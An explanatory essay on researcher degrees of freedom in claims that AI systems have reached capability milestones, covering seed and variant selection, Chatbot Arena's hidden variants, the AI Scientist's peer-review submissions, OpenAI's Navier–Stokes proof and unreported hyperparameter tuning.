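# Researcher degrees of freedom in claims that an AI capability milestone has been reached

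## What a milestone claim asserts and where choices enter

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in running, analysing and reporting a study that could reasonably have been made differently and can change its conclusion. Three psychologists introduced the term in 2011 to explain how honest experimenters kept publishing effects that did not exist. AI research involves the same kind of choices, and they matter a good deal when someone announces that a machine can now do something no machine could do before. Such an announcement is a milestone claim, a public statement that a named system has passed a stated threshold on a stated task, under stated or implied conditions. Examples are "this program beats professional players" and "this model solves 80% of these programming problems".

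Before claiming that an AI system has reached a milestone, a team has to decide how long to train the system, how many attempts to allow, which version to enter, what human help to permit and how to mark the answers. Often more than one option would have been defensible. The reader sees only one result and cannot tell from it how the other options would have turned out.

### The idea in psychology

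To make their case in *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) produced evidence for an impossible effect, that listening to a Beatles song made people almost a year and a half younger. They asked 20 undergraduates to listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", an instrumental that came with Windows 7, and then to give their date of birth and their father's age. Adjusted for father's age, the average age was 20.1 in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other, with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if no real effect exists, and psychologists conventionally count anything below 0.05 as a finding.

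They fabricated nothing, but later in the paper they reported the details they had first left out. They had tested 34 students, some of whom had listened to a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. They had looked at the results after roughly every ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had asked a dozen questions, including the square root of 100 and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award, and could have adjusted for any of several answers. Without father's age in the analysis, the difference shrank and the p-value rose to 0.33.

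To measure how much such freedoms increase false positives, the three simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers, so any "finding" was false. A researcher who runs one fixed test on such data gets a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group when the first test failed gave 7.7%, the option of controlling for gender gave 11.7%, and running three conditions but reporting any two of them, or all three, gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms together got a false positive 60.7% of the time. That is about the chance of getting at least one false positive in 18 independent tests, since 1 − 0.95^18 is roughly 0.60.

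Simmons and colleagues say this comes from ambiguity combined with the desire for a result, not from malice. In about 30 articles they reviewed, the cut-off for a reaction time "too slow" to count ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of those cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one helps.

A researcher who runs only one analysis can still get a misleading p-value, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Write y for the data, φ for the full set of analysis choices and T for the resulting test. A researcher who settles φ beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who fishes computes many versions and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither, and instead compute T(y; φ(y)), a single analysis whose details depend on the data. In one of their examples, psychologists reported that women at peak fertility more often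 wore red or pink. If the pattern had appeared only in pink, a paper about pink would have seemed just as natural, and the psychologists could still have said truthfully that they ran one test. But a p-value describes what would happen across all the data sets that might have come up, so it also depends on the analyses the researcher would have run on those other data sets.

AI testers can also inflate a score without meaning to. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a leading model scores zero on a task over many attempts, the task is more likely broken than the model incapable. This advice is sensible, but a team that looks for faults after every bad score, and seldom after a good one, will mostly find faults that lowered the score. The final score will then be too high, even though each repair is correct.

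### Fraud, error and leaked questions

Under the US rule for research that the Public Health Service funds, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) repeats that this definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The rule does not govern a company's announcement of a new model, but its definition is useful for separating misconduct from disagreement. Most researcher degrees of freedom are differences of opinion in this sense, because competent people could have chosen otherwise. Selective reporting can still become fraud, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2020) counts as falsification the omission of data or results so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. When selective reporting isn't fraud, the reason is usually that the person doing it believes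 the omitted runs were pilots, faulty or irrelevant.

Unlike a researcher degree of freedom, an honest error has a correct version. If a scoring script counts blank answers as right, its author will agree that it should not once someone points it out. But researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a model should get one attempt or three.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into a system's training data, is a separate problem. It makes the test a flawed measure of that system, however carefully the team made and reported its choices. It can also be unintentional. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways test data can enter training unnoticed. The team still has to decide afterwards how thoroughly to look for overlap and which questions to discard.

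### The working vocabulary

Many of the best-known milestone claims come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, which is a game, simulator or task world with its own rules, observations, permitted actions and rewards. A reward is a number that follows an action, such as points gained. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as one game. A training run is all the practice, sometimes millions of episodes, that produces one finished agent. A run involves many random choices, which programmers fix with a number called a seed. The same method with a different seed produces a different agent, sometimes a much worse one. A baseline is the older method, other model or human score that a team compares its new result with.

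A language model's harness is the software around it that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Anthropic's engineers point out that anyone who evaluates an "agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. They use "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that runs the whole test, "trial" for each attempt at a task, and "grader" for the logic that scores the attempt. Tuning means trying several settings of a method, prompt or tool and keeping the one that scores best. A specification is one complete set of choices about how to train, test, score and report a system.

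### System, task, conditions, threshold, judge

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks by separating each into the phenomenon it is meant to capture, the task, the metric and the claim its makers draw from the scores. A milestone claim can be divided in much the same way, except that it also includes a particular system and a threshold for that system to cross. Its parts are the system, the task, the conditions, the threshold and the judge, and each can involve a choice.

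The first choice is which system to report. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that a paper might give results for GPT-4 without mentioning that its author also tried Claude and Gemini. If the three results differ partly by luck, reporting only the most striking one is a form of selection, even if every number in the paper is accurate.

The task in a milestone claim is often less fixed than it looks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, defines a task as a set of instances, with a distribution that determines how often each one comes up. If the task is solving mazes, each maze is an instance. Suppose a system solves 95% of small mazes and 20% of large ones. It scores 57.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 87.5% on a test where nine mazes in ten are small. If the milestone is 80%, the choice of mix determines whether the system reaches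 it. Burden makes the same point by imagining that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur, in which case whether it was "good at chess" would depend on which opponents were counted.

Conditions include time limits, tools and computing power. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents do jobs such as building software from source code, on machines with different resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups. Most readers would not think of the machine's memory as part of the test.

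Hofman and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with an example from predicting how widely social-media posts will spread. With the same data and model specification, a researcher can report an accuracy close to 100% at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts, but can account for only about 35% of the variation in how many re-posts it will get. Very few posts reach 10, so a program that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. A threshold of over 90% accuracy is therefore trivial to meet on the yes-or-no question, and meeting it shows almost nothing about how well the model predicts the number of re-posts.

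The last choice is the judge, which may be a person, a program or another model. In a simulated customer-service test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was handling a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better outcome. It failed under the written criteria, but the company's engineers thought its solution was better. Both verdicts are defensible, and the score depends on which one is used.

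### Three kinds of claim

Whether any of these choices does harm depends on what the claimant is asserting. A possibility claim is the claim that a system did something at least once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by one of the company's internal systems, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the effort took 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Keeping the best of many attempts undermined the psychology experiments, but it does not weaken this proof, which would be just as strong if 9,999 of those agents had produced nothing useful.

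Repeated attempts do no damage here because the checker is so strict. If a checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, the chance that it would accept at least one in 10,000 independent bad attempts would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is above 99.99%. A significance test at the 5% level has an error rate fifty times higher than that checker's, so a handful of extra tries was enough to cause the damage that Simmons and colleagues measured.

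A reliability claim states how often a system does something. Anthropic's guide distinguishes two measures: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. The 98% is relevant to someone who needs a single correct program and can test the candidates, while the 42% is relevant to a customer who needs the booking to go through every time. Reporting the best of three as if it were the ordinary success rate is a serious distortion, although reporting the best of several attempts was harmless in the case of the proof.

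A slightly lenient judge has the opposite effect. If the true success rate is p and the judge accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the measured rate is p + f(1 − p). With p at 50% and f at one in a thousand, the measured rate is 50.05%, an error too small to notice. But the same judge makes a possibility claim worthless once the attempts run into the thousands, because it would probably accept at least one wrong answer even if the system never succeeded.

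A learning claim is the claim that a system acquired an ability under stated limits on help, data or experience, such as "The agent learned this game from the screen alone, with no human examples." If its makers had actually started it off with a recording of a skilled player, the learning claim would be false. The possibility and reliability claims would still hold, because the agent would still have finished the game and might still finish nine times in ten. The same distinction applies to arguments about the fluid-flow proof, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported along with the controversy around it. A dispute over whose ideas a system started from can undermine the claim that it reached a proof unaided, but it doesn't make the proof wrong.

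Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. This mistake is easy to make when reading headlines, because "AI can now do X" could describe any of the three.

### Never reported, in the appendix, in the headline

A team may leave a choice unreported, report it in a methods section, an appendix or the published code, or state it in the headline, meaning the title, the abstract or the opening lines of an announcement. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how often academic papers report one important choice, whether a model's reasoning mode was on. Many recent language models have this mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Users can often switch it on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed the setting.

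These levels call for different responses. When a choice is unreported, an outsider cannot tell whether it mattered or even whether there was one. The team may have tried only one setting, so the omission is not evidence of selection. When a choice is reported in the appendix, the team has been open about it, and any problem lies in how the result was then summarised. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented but recognisable example in which researchers test a small, cheap model with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it, so an honest result about one specification becomes a claim about a whole technology. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested,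 and they say that they are not alleging bad faith.

As that example shows, weak settings can also produce a false report that a milestone has not yet been reached, although most worry about researcher degrees of freedom concerns results that look too good.

Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy, asking authors to list every variable and condition. They expected that the complete version of the Beatles study would be nearly impossible to publish. Vaccaro would go further and have researchers record the history of their pilot tests when they register a plan in advance (preregistration). Vaccaro insists that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about all fifteen to weigh the result.

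### What carries over from psychology

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares errors in social psychology and machine learning. Psychologists tend to optimise for statistical significance without quite meaning to, while machine-learning researchers tend to optimise for beating the best published score. In both fields, researchers want a particular outcome, have many reasonable ways to proceed, and can see results before deciding which way to keep.

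The numbers from psychology do not carry over, because the 61% is the false-positive rate of a significance test and most AI claims involve no such test. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A typical milestone claim rests on a score and a threshold, and flexible choices inflate the score. Since scores on most AI tests have been rising, an inflated score usually means the milestone is announced too early. If choices add d points and the field gains g points a month, the announcement comes about d/g months early. According to Anthropic's guide, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 40% to over 80% in a year, or a little more than 3 points a month. At that pace, a 6-point advantage, the size of the hardware effect on Terminal-Bench, makes the announcement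 less than two months early. On a test that improves by half a point a month, the same advantage makes it a year early, which is enough to decide a bet on the date.

In one respect, this makes the typical AI error milder than its counterpart in psychology. A model whose 80% score in March was slightly inflated may have a successor that really does reach 80% by June, whereas no later experiment will find that a Beatles song makes people younger. Later progress doesn't make up for errors in claims about learning, because if an agent had human help, a stronger agent with the same help does not make the original claim true.

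In another respect AI research is worse placed, because its experiments are easier to repeat. An extra experiment with human volunteers takes money and weeks of work, which discourages endless retries. An extra run with a language model, Vaccaro observes, can cost pennies and take seconds, and the published paper need not mention it. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull a later estimate towards it, under 2,430 specifications that differed in such things as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Standard capability benchmarks leave researchers less freedom than this behavioural experiment did, because their questions and scoring are fixed. But a test of agents restores much of that freedom if each team builds its own harness.

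Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter little where real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. For a milestone claim, this means comparing the model's margin over the threshold with how far the open choices could have moved its score. If hardware alone can shift results on a test by 6 points, it could explain why a model cleared the threshold by 2 points, but not by 30.

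## Reporting the best of many seeds, runs or model variants

A team that trains the same agent ten times, changing only the seed, gets ten different scores. If the team publishes the highest one, part of that score is luck. The effect of this choice is easier to calculate than that of any other choice behind a milestone claim.

### What luck adds to the best of k runs

Suppose k runs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the mean). Let Φ(x) be the probability that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the mean. The probability that all k independent runs do so is Φ(x)^k, and it follows that the best of them has an expected score of

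μ + σ·e(k), where e(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. A computer can evaluate the multiplier e(k) for any k.

| Runs (k) | e(k) | Expected gain if σ is 5 points | Chance that the best run lands at least 10 points above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 21% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 46% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 90% |

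With a spread of 5 points, the best of 10 runs beats the average run by about 8 points and the best of 27 by about 10, even though the runs differ only by chance. The gain is already more than 4 points with three runs, and going from 10 runs to 100 adds less than 5.

The last column uses the formula for the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. The formula also applies to tasks that a system either completes or fails. An agent with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A video of one success, with no count of the attempts, is therefore compatible with almost any success rate.

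Real variants of a model are seldom independent, because they make many of the same mistakes. Luck that they share raises all their scores, so choosing the winner gains nothing from it. If ρ is the correlation between the variants' chance errors, the expected gain from choosing the winner shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated this correlation for five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, scored on the average of two tests. They got 0.46 when they treated the choice of individual questions as the source of luck, and 0.92 when they instead resampled whole subjects for the larger test. For 27 variants with a spread of 5 points, the gain falls from 10 points to about 7 with the lower correlation and about 3 with the higher.

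Variants may also differ in true ability. If τ is the standard deviation of their true abilities and σ is that of the chance errors, the winner leads the average variant by e(k)·√(τ² + σ²). A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck that will disappear on a fresh test. With ten variants and both standard deviations at 5 points, the winner leads by about 11 points on the original test and about half that on a fresh one.

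### Five seeds in reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem early because their runs take a lot of compute and vary widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used a standard algorithm, TRPO, to train a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run. They did this ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

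That p-value is more illustration than measurement. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will show a striking difference between the groups. A researcher who compares a new method with an old one using five runs of each has only one split, and can't tell whether it is one of the striking ones. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

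Henderson and colleagues observed that it was "not uncommon" for papers to report only the top few of several trials. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases contained routines for finding the best random seed. Such a routine directly applies the best-of-k formula, and its gains will disappear when someone else trains the agent with another seed.

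Averaging all the runs removes the selection but leaves a good deal of noise. If the results of single runs have standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of N runs has standard deviation σ√(2/N), or 0.63σ for five runs. By the usual calculation, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5σ at the 5% level needs about 63 runs of each method.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how much scores on Atari 100k vary when a team does only a few runs. In this test, an agent gets the equivalent of two or three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most earlier results on it rested on three or five runs. The researchers trained five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a team with fewer runs might have reported.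 The median score across games, which is the usual headline figure, varied so much that they estimated 50 to 100 runs were needed for a reliable figure. The published order of two algorithms, DER and OTR, was probably reversed.

Agarwal and colleagues also found a best-of-k effect within single runs. An agent's score fluctuates during training, and some teams reported its highest score instead of its final one. When they scored DER by the more generous method used for its rival CURL, DER came out far above CURL's published result. Most of the lead that had led readers to think CURL was the better algorithm came from the scoring method.

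Fifty runs are more than most projects can do. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games already take over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed ways to report results honestly from only a handful of runs. One is to report an interval instead of a single number. The researcher draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and recomputes the overall score. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. They warn that this range is too narrow when there are only three runs. They also propose replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all the scores, which a few extreme scores cannot change much.

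Their other proposal, the performance profile, is a curve showing the share of runs that exceeded each possible score. It suits milestone claims especially well because a milestone is a threshold, and the curve shows how often the method crosses it. The same experiment could be reported as "reached human level" or "reached human level in 2 runs out of 10", but only the second lets readers tell whether the method reaches that level reliably or only sometimes.

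### Thirty questions and twenty seeds

The same problem arises when testing language models. A trained model usually picks each word partly at random, so its score on the same test can change from run to run. The seed here controls the randomness in the test rather than in training, so trying another seed takes less compute than training another model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. One test, AIME'24, has 30 questions from an American school competition, so each question is worth 3.3 points.

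They report that single-attempt accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure seems too high. If chance affects each of 30 questions independently, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and in their later results on AIME'24 it ranges from about 3 to 9 points for models that score above 20%. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between a model's good and bad runs. Even the smaller standard deviations are large compared with the improvements claimed for new methods.

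One of the models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8. By the formula, the best of ten runs should score about 36%. DeepScaleR, the most successful attempt to improve the model by further reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0%. A team could have reported nearly all of that improvement without any further training, by reporting the best of ten runs of the original model.

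Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested a range of published models on six mathematics tests under uniform conditions, with ten seeds on each of the small tests. Most of the models that other teams had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning did not beat the original by a statistically significant margin. The OpenRS team had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but in the re-test its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the original. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both AIME'24 and AIME'25. Most of the gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, also held up. OpenThinker-7B, for example, scored 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from.

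Lucky seeds do not explain all the vanished gains. The OpenRS team averaged 32 attempts per question, which should have reduced the chance error to about one point. Something else must explain most of that gap, and differences in test settings are an obvious candidate.

Another limit of repeating a test is that the questions stay the same. Ten seeds average out the luck in a model's answers, but the model may still happen to suit those 30 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that two other retrained models, II-Thought and FastCuRL, improved modestly on the 2024 questions but showed no significant gain on the 2025 ones. They read this as overfitting, which more runs on the 2024 questions could not have revealed.

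### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes the chance of one AI model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

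In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues showed that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names, see how each one scored and publish only the result they preferred. By sampling the site's head-to-head model comparisons between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

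Outsiders could not see how the 27 versions scored, so they can't tell how much Meta gained from having so many, or whether it took the highest scorer. The site's rules allowed the practice. The count does establish that Meta had the opportunity to choose the best result, and that nobody reading the leaderboard could have known how many versions there were.

To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues simulated a company that enters more and more variants and keeps the best. The body of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. They also ran a test on the real site, where two entries that were secretly the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

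The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. They object that the simulation plotted the highest of a set of random numbers whose spread the researchers had chosen. In the operators' own simulation, based on real votes, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the same plot, distinguishes picking a variant that is truly better, which the operators regard as part of a benchmark's job, from picking one that was merely lucky. The operators also point out that the identical models' margins of error overlap.

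The two sides differ partly because they assume different numbers of votes. The identical models had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11. Two ratings with that much noise typically differ by about 15 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary, as the operators say. But by the formulas above, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points on average from the same noise, more than the gap that held four competitors. With 3,000 votes, the standard error would be around 6 and the best of 50 would gain roughly 14 points, close to the operators' figure.

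If choosing the best of 20 variants raises the score by 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Variances add, so if noise alone has a standard deviation of 11 points, it accounts for only about 8 of the 50 points. The leaderboard's operators are right that the rest reflects real differences between the variants, since users do prefer the chosen one. But selection still affects comparisons between companies. When one company enters the best of 27 variants and another enters its only model, the leaderboard compares the first company's best variant with a typical model from the second. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the company with the weaker models on average could come out ahead.

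As a remedy, the operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would label the released model's rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The new votes are free of selection bias, but if the old votes stay in the calculation, the new ones only dilute the bias. After 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the original bias would remain, or about 7 of the 11 points. The site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated in April 2026), extend the label to every model that was tested anonymously and later released, until "enough" new votes arrive. Developers may still test several variants, and the site gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, which would have let readers see k.

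When k is unknown, an outsider can turn the question round and ask how many hidden variants a lead could survive. Yang and Chen do this for leaderboards. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors. If the winner was the best of 27 variants, the required lead rises, by an amount that depends on how alike the variants were. In the scenarios they tried, 27 related variants counted for as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, which puts the requirement at roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors. (They borrow the number 27 from the Meta case as a reference point and do not suggest that other developers tried as many.)

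They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models by their average score on six tests. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one directly below it, 391 failed even the ordinary test, which makes no allowance for selection, so hidden variants were the lesser problem on most of that leaderboard. Selection changes the result only for leads that are large enough to pass the ordinary test but too small to pass a stricter one. One claim near the top would lose its support if the developer had tried as few as three variants, while another, from a later version of the leaderboard, survived every adjustment.

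### Choosing which papers to submit

The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners built the AI Scientist, a system that proposes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada, Lange and colleagues announced the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review. They submitted three papers, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

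The researchers picked three of the about 40 ideas that the system produced in two batches. For each of the three, they ran the whole process several times with different seeds, read the resulting papers and submitted the one they judged best. The team describes this selection in the body of the paper but mentions only the three submissions in the abstract. The team also says it wanted to know whether the system could produce "at least one" successful paper, not how often it would.

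*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later account by Yamada, Lange and colleagues, defends the filtering by arguing that the same papers would have been produced without it, among others and at greater cost. That is a good defence of the claim that an acceptance is possible, but one acceptance in three is not a success rate, because the three papers were chosen as the best of a larger set. Even if they had been a random sample, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

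The possibility claim has its own weakness, because it relies on the judgment of workshop reviewers. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Even if each of the three papers had only a 20% chance of acceptance, far below that of an ordinary submission, the chance that at least one would get in would still be 49%. Reviewers also miss flaws. When the team examined the code behind the accepted paper, it found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could undermine the results. Neither of the two reviewers whose reports Yamada and colleagues reprint had raised this. The team's own researchers did agree that the paper was good enough for a workshop, and that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The acceptance is sound evidence that the system could write a paper that workshop reviewers would accept, but picking the best-looking papers for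 fallible reviewers doesn't help to show whether it could do reliable research.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Using roughly 10,000 agents did not weaken OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because the proof itself is the evidence for the result. Choosing the highest of many scores makes it unreliable evidence of how a system will do next time, but a proof is not a prediction about the system. After the Lean check, people only have to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the prize problem, which is no harder after 10,000 attempts than after one.

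The same reasoning applies to other results that anyone can check directly, such as the factors of a large number or a program that demonstrably sorts a list. It no longer holds once someone uses the result to support a claim about the system that produced it.

The reported cost of a result can depend on whether it includes the other problems attempted. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI said in a statement, quoted on Simon Willison's AI weblog, that the agents worked on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. They produced about 300 billion tokens (word fragments), of which about 130 billion went into Navier–Stokes. For the cost of this proof alone, it is reasonable to count only the 130 billion. An estimate of what it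 costs to get a proof of this importance from such a system should include all 300 billion, 2.3 times as many, because nobody knew in advance which problem the agents would solve.

Success rates are harder to work out. The 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, so they can't be counted as 10,000 independent attempts. The natural unit is the whole 88-hour effort, and OpenAI described one effort on this problem, which succeeded. By the standard 95% bound, that is compatible with any success rate above 5%. Counted by problem, the September announcement reported a solution to one of the six Millennium problems that Quanta Magazine describes as still open before then. A headline saying that AI can now solve Millennium problems was true of one problem that week, which is little evidence about whether AI could solve another.

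The number of attempts affects a claim of autonomy only if people did some of the choosing. The AI Scientist's makers picked its ideas and its final papers, so the system did not show that it could tell its good work from its bad. In OpenAI's case, a program could identify a finished proof, so no human had to pick the winner at the end. People could still have decided which problems to attempt or which lines of work to continue. Quanta Magazine reports that the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Determining how much the system did alone would require a record of what people told the agents and when, which a count of the agents cannot replace.

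## Unreported tuning of methods and comparisons

Users of any machine-learning method must choose its settings, such as the size of the model, the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) or the wording of a prompt. A team tunes these settings by trying several and keeping the best, much as it might pick the best of several seeds. When someone repeats the experiment on new data, a lucky seed loses all of its advantage, but a tuned setting keeps part of it because some learning rates really do work better than others.

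Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, checked how much of a tuned result was luck. They used an automatic tuner to find good settings for the language models of the time, then retrained the best models from scratch with new random seeds. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The tuner's best runs beat the average rerun by roughly 0.4 points, or about one standard deviation. The best tuned model beat earlier versions of the same design by more than 10 points, so very little of its advantage came from a lucky run.

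### What a held-out test repairs

When a team chooses the setting with the best score, that score still overstates how well the setting will do later. As with model variants, the winner has usually had better luck than the rest. If the real differences between settings have a standard deviation of 4 points and the differences due to luck have a standard deviation of 3, then 64% of the winner's lead over the average setting is real, and the other 36% will disappear on new items.

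A held-out test, whose items the developers do not use until they have finalized the method, removes this bias. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an automated research system that goes further by using three separate sets of data: one to guide the search, one only to pick the final candidate, and one to give the reported score. The second set is useful because a long search can fit the quirks of the first. The system set aside 20% of its training data for the first two sets.

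A held-out test set no longer protects against inflated scores if developers see their test score, change a setting and test again, because they are then tuning on the test. Even if they avoid this, the results don't show whether they tuned the competing method as carefully as their own.

### The expected best of n trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how a best score should grow with the amount of tuning. Let V be the score from a randomly chosen setting. The chance that all n independent trials score v or less is P(V ≤ v)^n, and the chance that they all score below v is P(V < v)^n. Subtracting one from the other gives the chance that the best score is exactly v, so the expected best score is

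Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n], summed over all possible scores v.

Unlike the best-of-k formula for seeds, this one assumes no bell curve. A team can put in the scores it already has from tuning.

Suppose a method scores 60, 65 or 80 equally often, depending on the setting. One trial gives 68.3 on average. The best of five trials is 60 with probability 0.4%, 65 with probability 12.8% and 80 with probability 86.8%, which averages 78.0. We can compare this method with a steadier one that scores 70, 72 or 74 equally often.

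| Trials for each method | Sensitive method (60, 65 or 80) | Steady method (70, 72 or 74) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| 10 | 79.7 | 74.0 |

With one trial each, the steady method wins by almost 4 points, but with five each, the sensitive method wins by more than 4. Two teams could therefore publish opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Comparisons with unequal numbers of trials are even more misleading. A team that compared the sensitive method after five trials with the same method after one would expect to see an "improvement" of 9.7 points.

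Dodge and colleagues found such a reversal in practice when they tried 50 random settings for each of two programs that sort sentences by sentiment, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) and a neural network. The simple model had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did better with more.

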